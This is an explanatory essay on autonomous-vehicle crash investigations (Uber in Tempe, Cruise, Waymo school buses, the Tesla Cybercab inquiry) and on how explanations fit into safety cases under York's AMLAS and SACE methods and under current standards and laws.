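After a crash, investigators need the vehicle's records and often the company's help to interpret them. Whether anyone else learns why the crash happened depends largely on what the company discloses.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash. Uber gave it data from the whole trip, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

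| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
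| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on the object's type. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was crossing. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

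The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than the system allowed. The software then held back its braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. After that second, it was designed to brake as hard as allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

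The record therefore explains the lack of emergency braking quite well, but it is less clear about why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalking. In its analysis, the agency instead treats the classification failure and the missing goal as separate limitations. Neither passage identifies what in the sensor data made a woman with a bicycle look like a vehicle.

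### What the safety driver could know

The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the software was repeatedly reclassifying something ahead. The car gave no alert when it began to hold back its braking. Its first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to stop. But the operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

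A clearer written explanation on the tablet would probably not have helped an operator who was looking at her phone, but an early warning sound might have. According to Volvo's simulations, the car's own collision-warning system, which was off while Uber's software drove, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car's automatic brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

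The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction at that time. She was familiar with the system, having completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. However, a driver who understands a system's limits can still stop watching for them, and the NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails.

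### The software's reasons and Uber's reasons

A software log can show that the car held back its braking, but not why anyone designed it to do so. For that, investigators needed interviews, policies and staff records:

| Question | What the software or vehicle did | What the company had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car predict the wrong path? | It discarded the woman's earlier positions | Uber tested without enough protection against this limitation |
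| Why did it not brake hard? | It held back braking, then judged the collision unavoidable | Uber feared false alarms and relied on the operator |
| Why did Volvo's system not brake? | It switched off when Uber's software was driving | Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible |
| Why did nobody else notice the danger? | No second person was in the car | Uber had moved from two operators to one, partly to run more cars |

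The NTSB found that Uber had removed protections without adequately replacing them. Uber had reasons for removing them. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. False alarms can also cause crashes, as the driverless taxi's stop for a shadow shows. But Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers while testing software that made no allowance for them, on a route its fleet had driven about 50,000 times. It also filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

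The braking limits show how closely the two kinds of explanation are connected. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, instant braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed to just under 30 kilometres an hour. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 56 kilometres an hour. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped much less than the first figure suggests.

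The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency contributed, as did where the woman crossed and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An explanation limited to the software would have left out most of these factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions, allow for jaywalkers and brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber tested several changes together, so the simulation does not show which would have been enough.

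### What event recorders must store

Uber's log held far more than ordinary crash recorders do. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data, mostly on the vehicle's motion and equipment. The module for driver-assistance systems recorded nothing about those systems because they were off.

US rules do not require every car to have an event data recorder, but if a car has one, it must store 15 basic items, including speed, accelerator position, whether the driver was braking, seat-belt use and airbag timing. The original rule covers the 5 seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a rule to extend this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. More readings give a better account of the car's motion, but none of the 15 items shows why the software made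 a decision.

California requires automated vehicles to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, requires a record of whether the driver or the system was in control. It includes when the system switched on or off, requested a takeover or began an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrode it. The record also gives a broad cause for each takeover request, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a failure. An investigator could learn that an unplanned event caused the request, but might need other data to find out what the event was, such as a mattress in the road.

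The Tempe crash shows that a record of actions can easily mislead. The car slowed from 72 to 65 kilometres an hour in the last 4 seconds before the alert. Uber's planning data showed that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who had only the speeds might conclude that it had detected the woman and started to brake.

The same speeds would also fit a car that never detected her, one that detected her but thought she was standing still, and one that predicted the collision but withheld braking. Engineers would have to repair the sensors in the first car, the tracking in the second and the braking rules in the third. Investigators need a record of the software's decisions, or a way to replay them, to tell these cases apart. IEEE 7001 has a level for investigators that adds the reasons for decisions, which would meet part of this need, but the standard is voluntary.

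### What Cruise left out

Cruise failed to properly disclose a crash involving one of its driverless taxis, although the vehicle's records were good enough for it to do so. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it at up to roughly 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

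Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the taxi had wrongly identified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The taxi's cameras had recorded the dragging, so Cruise could know about it without a new method for interpreting neural networks. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its response, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next day.

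Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the San Francisco mayor's office that day. They tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they had planned to rely on the video to show it. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company's public statements focused on the human driver who had hit the woman first.

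The omission mattered because an official who knew only about the first impact would ask whether any vehicle could have avoided a person thrown in front of it. Learning about the second movement would lead the official to ask whether every Cruise taxi might drive off with someone underneath, and only that possibility is a reason to take the fleet off the road immediately.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. The company then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November.

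Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to deceive them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, though it cited cost and competition.

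One sentence would have been better than the raw video: "After the collision, our vehicle moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres." The staff could have said this without knowing anything about the software.

### Waymo, school buses and a software fix

In the next case, people outside Waymo supplied much of the early evidence. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a driverless Waymo taxi had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that the investigation covered 2,000 vehicles.

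The news prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. The district's bus drivers had not told it about any such incidents, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November, the district had counted 19 since August. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD wrote that five had happened after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place, including one in which a student was still in the road.

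NHTSA's questions to Waymo show what investigators want to know while a fleet is still running. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether Waymo had stopped operating when students board and leave buses, as the district had requested, and whether it had made a suitable software fix. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) followed on 3 December, to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, NHTSA wanted incident reports, Waymo's approach to safety around stopped buses, and whether that approach varied by location. Even a good explanation of the Atlanta incident would not have answered these requests on its own.

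Waymo filed a software recall on 10 December after its cars passed school buses in Austin. In a statement quoted in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the recall related to "appropriately slowing and stopping in these scenarios". The statement describes what the cars had to do better, but a parent could not learn from it why they had driven past the buses.

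Incidents continued after the software fix. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others, and has not yet determined a probable cause. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it had finished updating the vehicles. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

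The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if 40 of 100 incidents happened in the three school months before the fix and 60 in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have halved, from about 13 to about 7. Waymo's fleet may also have driven more after the fix, so a fair comparison needs the number of times its cars met a stopped bus. Outsiders cannot calculate even the monthly rates, because the published information does not include the total number of incidents. Still, if the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones, Waymo's fix was incomplete, and if they had a different cause, its account of the problem was incomplete.

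### Twenty-one questions about the Cybercab

The US inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab concerns the vehicle's certification and does not involve a crash. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with cars that have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and NHTSA opened the inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

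A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports that Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully. NHTSA asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car without a driver. It also asks about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. One standard requires a foot control that lets the driver brake, and the Cybercab does not appear to have one.

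Tesla asked for eight more weeks and received one more month, until 30 October. The public version of its answer is one sentence, quoted in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026): "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." As of 6 November 2026, this filing was the latest public step in the inquiry. Tesla has meanwhile said it aims to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year, according to *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (Claims Journal, 2026).

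NHTSA can read the confidential version of Tesla's answer, but the public version is empty, so a buyer, a passenger or a pedestrian in Austin cannot assess the answer. Companies can reasonably keep designs and test methods secret if competitors could copy them. Tesla has a much weaker case for withholding a bare list of the standards it considers inapplicable, since the list would reveal little about how to build the car. NHTSA can reject claims of confidentiality, and could require Tesla to publish a version with only the sensitive parts removed.

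Zoox, which also makes robotaxis, took a more open route by petitioning NHTSA for permission, which it received in July 2026 (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). NHTSA normally publishes petitions for exemption from its standards and invites comments, so the public can challenge the reasoning before NHTSA decides. It is also rewriting several standards to account for driverless vehicles, but the existing ones remain in force until it finishes (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

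Even complete answers to the 21 requests might reveal little about how the Cybercab drives. A separate petition about driving alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video as the petitioner's evidence. A video might show a car passing a sign too fast, but not whether the car missed the sign, had the wrong school hours in its map, or read the limit correctly and exceeded it anyway. If the allegation is true, NHTSA will need Tesla's internal records to find out which of these happened.

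Confidentiality can also affect people seeking compensation. US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. An injured person may therefore read a detailed public explanation of a crash but still have to obtain the company's records, or expert testimony about them, to prove the same facts in court.

### Reading cases in hindsight

These cases became public because something had gone badly wrong or a regulator had become suspicious. They cannot show how often explanations prevent harm, because when a remote operator reads a good message and stops a taxi in time, there is no accident to investigate.

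Ordinary collisions also get much less attention. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, much as the van hit the driverless taxi. The NTSB counted these crashes but did not reconstruct each one second by second. Some may have happened because the test vehicle braked needlessly, and others because the driver behind was looking at a phone.

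Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Anyone who reads the Tempe timeline knows that the object whose classification keeps changing is a woman in danger, so an alert at the first change seems an obvious remedy. But suppose the software reclassified objects 50 times an hour and almost all of them were harmless. The alert would interrupt the operator every 72 seconds on average, and the operator would soon learn to ignore it. To find out whether such an alert would help, engineers must also examine the logs of uneventful drives, which accident investigators rarely have reason to request.

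## Explanations inside a safety case

A regulator has to decide whether a driverless taxi service is safe enough before the service has much of an accident record. The company's safety case is supposed to give the regulator good grounds for that decision, and explanations can have three different roles in it:

- **Evidence about the system.** Engineers learn that the taxi's detector reacts to shadows, and use this to choose tests or to limit where the taxi may drive.
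- **A safety requirement.** Remote operators act on what the taxi reports, so a missing or false message is a hazard that the company must control.
- **The safety case as an explanation.** The document itself tells regulators, and sometimes the public, why the company believes the taxi is safe.

An explanation that works in one role may not work in another. A heat map that helps an engineer find a fault might only confuse an operator, and a company can write a clear safety case for a system whose individual decisions nobody can explain.

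### Where York's methods ask for explanations

Researchers at the University of York have published two step-by-step methods for building these safety cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component, such as the taxi's pedestrian detector. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole vehicle and its surroundings. Both methods supply argument patterns, which are argument diagrams with gaps for a company to fill in.

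AMLAS has six stages. Engineers establish what the component must do to keep the vehicle safe, turn this into measurable requirements, and check the data. They then train the model, verify it on data not used to develop it, and check that it still meets its requirements inside the vehicle. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, expect at least two kinds of requirement: performance, such as how often the detector is right, and robustness, such as whether it still works in fog or glare. They mention interpretability only as one of the practical qualities developers may want, and developers must show that pursuing these has not compromised safety. A company could therefore complete AMLAS with a detector nobody can explain.

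SACE has eight stages, divided into 31 activities. They run from defining where the system will operate, through finding hazardous scenarios and checking the design, to testing the finished system. SACE repeatedly requires engineers to explain their work by recording and justifying the main design decisions and saying why their tests are sufficient. If the taxi is designed to brake hard without confirmation from a second sensor, the company has to record and defend that choice before the taxi enters service. None of the 31 activities requires the system itself to explain its decisions.

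An online guide from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy goes further and says developers should be able to explain the system's decisions "when required". It gives four reasons: to justify a decision, to correct errors during training, to improve performance, and to discover what influences learning. Most of these help developers, and none covers an operator who must decide what to do next. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward considers a wider range of people and situations. Ward suggests that a project where no accident is acceptable may prioritise predicting the model's behaviour over explaining accidents afterwards. In 2020, Ward and Ibrahim Habli also published a pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for a particular audience and setting. A company could add this pattern to its AMLAS argument.

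| Role of the explanation | AMLAS | SACE |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the system | Optional | Optional |
| Safety requirement | Not among the minimum requirements | A note warns about misinformed operators, but no activity requires explanations for them |
| Safety case as an explanation | Required for the component | Required for the whole system |

### Two networks with similar scores

McDermid and colleagues give a medical example of explanations as evidence. Doctors in intensive care must judge when a patient on a ventilator is ready to start breathing without it. The researchers trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready in the next hour, and evaluated them on another 231. They used DeepLIFT to estimate how much each network relied on each input.

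| Network | Accuracy | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86.5% | Alertness, depth of breathing and the ventilator's mode; age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence |
| Deep neural network | 87.1% | Alertness, but also age and gender, with less weight on several signs that doctors would normally consider |

The network with the slightly lower score was more consistent with clinical knowledge. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to suspect an important difference between the networks.

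The charts do not show which network is safer. McDermid and colleagues warn that a network can be biased even if it ignores age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement with doctors does not prove that a network predicts better, because the other network might have found a useful pattern that doctors overlook. The regulator could ask for each network's error rate among older and younger patients, and for a trial at another hospital. Those results would deserve more weight in a safety case than the charts, but the regulator might not have known to ask for them without the charts.

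Explanations can also reveal a false assumption in a calculation. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector. It must find a real sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and its chance of reporting a nonexistent sign must be below 1% in each frame. If the camera takes 10 frames a second, a detector at the 1% limit would report a nonexistent sign every 10 seconds on average, so the car cannot brake for every report.

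Suppose the car therefore waits for three reports in a row before braking. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three would be one in a million, and the car would brake for a nonexistent sign about once in 28 hours. But if the detector mistakes an advertising board for a sign in one frame, it will probably do so in the next two as well, and the car might brake every time it passes that board. Engineers who learn that the board's red border caused the first error also learn that the errors aren't independent, so the one-in-a-million figure is wrong.

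McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations could help keep a safety case up to date once the system is in service. In the invented example of the taxi fleet, counting the needless hard stops was enough to show that an assumption in the safety case had failed. But the company had to know what caused the stops before it could decide to keep the taxis off the road in low winter sun.

### A misinformed operator as a hazard

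Hawkins and colleagues describe an "unsafe override" as one of the dangers of handing control to a human. The system is behaving safely, but the person monitoring it doesn't understand what it is doing or why, takes control, and makes the situation more dangerous. This warning appears in a note, and SACE's notes are only advice, so a company following SACE has to decide whether to turn the warning into a safety requirement.

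SACE already contains an example of a requirement about messages to people. The alarms on an autonomous insulin pump must not needlessly distract or disturb intensive-care nurses. A requirement can cover what a message contains as well as how disruptive it is. In the sentence form that Hawkins and colleagues recommend, the taxi company might write:

> When the taxi requests help from a remote operator, the taxi shall show within 2 seconds what it has detected, which sensors disagree and what it will do if nobody answers.

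Engineers then have to look for ways in which the message could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they take each part of a design and apply a list of guidewords to it, such as "more", "less" and "other than". Hawkins and colleagues suggest extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "erroneous but credible" for information that is wrong but believable. These guidewords also work well for messages:

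| Guideword | What could go wrong with the message | What the operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Less | It omits a second pedestrian | Send the taxi on when the first one has crossed |
| Other than | It describes a person lying in the road as debris | Tell the taxi to drive over it |
| Intermittent | The warning disappears whenever the detector's score dips | Assume that the danger has passed |
| Erroneous but credible | It reports "Slowing for traffic ahead" after a stop for a pedestrian | Clear the taxi to continue without checking the video |

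The last of these is the hardest for an operator to catch because the message looks normal. The company therefore has to test the messages against the system's real decisions before operators depend on them.

### A worked argument for remote operators

Suppose the taxi company wants to argue that its remote operators rarely respond dangerously. It defines a hazardous request as a request for help where a wrong response could injure someone. For example, a taxi might request help after stopping for a person on the ground whom the operator could mistake for a shadow. The figures in this argument are invented.

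- **Main claim:** Wrong responses by remote operators pose an acceptably low risk in the approved district.
  - **Strategy:** Argue over how often hazardous requests arise, what operators learn from them, how they respond, and what happens if they respond wrongly.
    - **Claim:** Hazardous requests are rare. **Evidence:** Fleet logs show 2 per 1,000 hours of driving.
    - **Claim:** The taxi's messages are true and contain what the operator needs. **Evidence:** Not yet available.
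    - **Claim:** Operators respond correctly. **Evidence:** They made no wrong responses in 60 simulated hazardous requests.
    - **Claim:** The taxi blocks most dangerous instructions. **Evidence:** Not yet available.
  - **Assumption:** The simulated requests are as difficult as real ones, and the 60 results are independent.

From 60 correct responses out of 60, the company can say with 95% confidence only that operators get no more than about 4.9% of such requests wrong. If operators got a proportion *p* of requests wrong, their chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%.

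At 2 hazardous requests per 1,000 hours, an error rate of 4.9% would produce about 0.1 wrong responses per 1,000 hours, or 1 in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 taxis that each work 10 hours a day would drive that far into its luck in 10 days. The true rate could be much lower, but the trials cannot show that it is. More trials would help, though slowly:

| Trials with no wrong response | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit on wrong responses |
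|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 6 operators each completed 10 of the 60, and each operator either understands the display and always gets this type of request right, or misunderstands it and always gets it wrong. The trials would then give only 6 independent results, and the upper limit on the proportion of operators who misunderstand the display would be about 39%. The company would learn more from testing 60 operators once each.

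The rate of hazardous requests is uncertain too. If the company calculated it from 20 requests in 10,000 hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9 per 1,000 hours. Multiplying this by the 4.9% error rate raises the upper limit on the rate of wrong responses to about 1 in 7,000 hours.

More trials would not supply all the missing evidence. If researchers wrote the messages for the simulator, the messages were presumably true, so the company still has to test whether the taxi's own messages are faithful. It should also show some operators the video without the message. If they do as well as operators who see both, the message may add little to safety.

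An operator who responds well in a quiet laboratory might do worse at the end of a night shift, when three taxis need help at once. The company therefore needs trials with realistic staffing and workloads, followed by records of how operators respond in service. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 research projects on the safety of autonomous systems and AI. They found that only one, on AI for an ambulance service, had used a method for studying the wider work system, including the staff, their tasks and their organisation.

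Finally, the taxi could check each instruction before obeying it. If it reliably blocked 9 out of 10 dangerous instructions, the limit on how often it carries one out would fall from once in 10,000 hours to once in 100,000. But the taxi cannot refuse to move whenever it detects a pedestrian, because operators then couldn't get it moving again after it mistook a shadow for a person. The check is most likely to fail when a real person looks like a false alarm, which is also when the operator is most likely to be wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of operator error and check failure as if they were independent would therefore make the service look safer than it is.

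### What outsiders can check

A safety case also has to explain the system to people who did not build it. Hawkins and colleagues say companies should document and communicate how they judge whether an autonomous car's risk is acceptable, because the engineers who build the car make that judgment while passengers and other road users bear the risk. Regulators may be able to read the full safety case, but the public usually sees at most a summary.

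Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) is a recent example. The company operates robotaxis in Las Vegas with a person supervising in the vehicle, and planned to open a fully driverless public service in 2026. In its safety case, Motional claims that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. It supports this with three groups of claims: that the company manages safety responsibly, that the vehicle can cope with failures, and that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human.

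That is a sensible outline, and the document describes many of the company's procedures. A Safety Review Board approves safety cases and decides whether to release software. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company has a policy for taking vehicles off the road. But the document includes little of the evidence behind its main claims:

| What Motional reports | What an outsider can check | What is missing |
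|---|---|---|
| The base car earned a Top Safety Pick+ award | The award, with the institute that gave it | Any link to how well the car drives itself |
| More than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident | Crash reports that companies file with NHTSA | The total number of crashes and who decided fault |
| Each major software release completes 15 years' worth of simulated driving | Nothing directly | The scenarios, the pass marks and the failures |
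| The car drives at least as well as a competent human | Nothing directly | The measure, the threshold and the results |
| Remote agents complete a training programme | Nothing directly | How often they make mistakes |

The 2 million miles are limited evidence of safety. Even with no at-fault incidents in that distance, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per million miles, at 95% confidence. The total also covers several generations of vehicle, so it is even weaker evidence about the current one. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so 2 million miles are too few to show whether a robotaxi does better.

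The document describes explanations for operators and passengers only briefly. Passengers have a tablet that shows the route and what the car perceives around it. Remote agents receive "relevant real-time information" about the vehicle, can suggest a way out of an unusual situation, and can order it to make a safe stop. Motional stresses that the vehicle stays in control and responsible for driving safely. However, the document does not specify whether agents see the reason for a request, or whether anyone has tested that the reason is true. It also does not mention CW-Net, although researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car.

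Motional's public summary refers readers who want more technical detail to a "Section 6(c)" that does not exist in it. This is probably an editing mistake, but it shows that a public summary needs checking too. Motional also warns that its practices may change and that the summary may not fully match them.

Companies have good reason to keep parts of a safety case private, such as details that would help someone attack the vehicle. But they could publish the top levels of the argument, the threshold for each main claim, the latest result and the claims that still lack support. The entry for the remote operators might be a single line: "No wrong responses in 60 trials; upper limit 4.9%; not yet tested on night shifts." Outsiders still could not verify the result, but they would know what evidence to ask for.

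### What standards and laws require

Some standards and laws require a safety case or something similar, but none of the main rules for road vehicles makes an interpretable model a general condition of approval.

| Rule | Status | Safety case | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Required for the whole product, with independent assessment | No required technique and no general duty to explain each decision |
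| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 | Requires a safety argument for AI in the vehicle | Can support the argument |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, not yet fully in effect | Regulations are to set the detailed requirements for approval | Clear takeover requests, and truthful safety information for the authorities |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding on approvals in countries that apply it | Manufacturer must document its safety concept for assessors | Takeover signals for drivers and records for investigators |
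| Draft UN rules for automated driving systems | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 | Required, along with an audit of how the company manages safety | Information for users about the system and their role |

UL 4600 is the standard most directly concerned with safety cases. It requires a company to support its claims with arguments and evidence, and to keep checking them after the vehicle enters service. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance. Motional says it uses "relevant elements" of UL 4600, which is a weaker claim than saying an independent assessor has found that the company meets the standard.

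ISO/PAS 8800 deals more closely with machine learning, including data, training and monitoring in service. A manufacturer might use explanations to show why a model failed a test, but could also support its safety argument with other evidence.

Britain's Act requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car may ask its user to take over, the user must be able to notice the request and have enough time to respond, and the car must deal safely with a user who does not. These conditions do not require the car to explain its request. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they must provide. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

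Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must signal a takeover request visually and with a sound or vibration. The car must record the broad reason for the request but need not tell the driver what it is. The draft UN rules would cover a much wider range of automated vehicles. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote on them for June 2026. If the forum adopted them, they were due to take effect in early 2027.

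A company could therefore comply with all these rules even if its engineers could not explain some of the model's decisions. Complying would be harder if the company could not explain why it considers the vehicle safe.

### Can a safety case do without explanations?

In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that critical decisions should rest only on interpretable models. A simple explanation could replace a complex model if it matched the model in every case, but otherwise the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user may not know when. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs have a clear meaning, such as a patient's age or blood pressure.

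McDermid and colleagues see a trade-off between interpretability and capability, and reply that a company may be justified in choosing a more powerful model if investigators can still analyse its decisions afterwards. This reply is most convincing for camera images. A single high-definition frame contains more than 6 million numbers, and nobody has written a short set of rules that can reliably find a pedestrian among them. Readable rules can still be dangerous. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could have read the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed.

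Rudin's argument is harder to dismiss for the software that plans the car's path. CW-Net's planner chose between paths using named concepts, and the reported loss of driving ability was under 1%. A company that can get nearly the same performance from a planner its engineers can inspect should have to justify using one they can't.

Others would rely on testing and monitoring. Dong and colleagues show how a safety case can support a reliability claim without examining the model's internal workings. They estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel a randomly chosen input. The estimate combines information about which inputs the system will meet in use with tests of whether small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer. Supporters could add that examiners license human drivers without knowing how a driver's brain recognises a pedestrian.

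It is hard to know which conditions to test. Suppose a detector is wrong in 20% of images with long shadows and 0.01% of other images. If 1 image in 1,000 has a long shadow, the overall error rate is about 0.03%. If that share rises to 1 in 100 in winter, the error rate rises sevenfold, to about 0.21%. Engineers could discover this by testing images with long shadows separately, but they need a reason to do that, and an explanation of one mistake might provide that reason. Monitoring has a similar problem. Hawkins and colleagues consider defining the limits that a monitor should enforce one of the biggest challenges, and a monitor that also mistakes shadows for people would not catch the fault.

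Defenders of testing can fairly answer that an explanation only suggests the problem, and that tests establish how serious it is. This supports a more moderate view, that explanations add useful evidence to a safety case but are not enough on their own. McDermid and colleagues take a similar view. They doubt that methods for checking machine learning will become as rigorous as those for conventional software, so they expect explanations to become more important, but only as part of a larger argument.

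Weak evidence may do harm, because a persuasive heat map could make a certifier less demanding about tests. The best way to address this risk is to treat the heat map like any other measurement. The company should report how often the method is wrong and which claim the map supports, and should check whether the other evidence would support that claim without the map.

The moderate view works well for explanations as evidence about the system, but it underestimates their importance as a safety requirement. If remote operators can respond safely only when they receive a message showing what the taxi has detected, the safety case depends on that message as much as on the brakes. Even with excellent test results for its pedestrian detector, a fleet would be unsafe if its operators regularly mistook people for shadows and sent taxis towards them.
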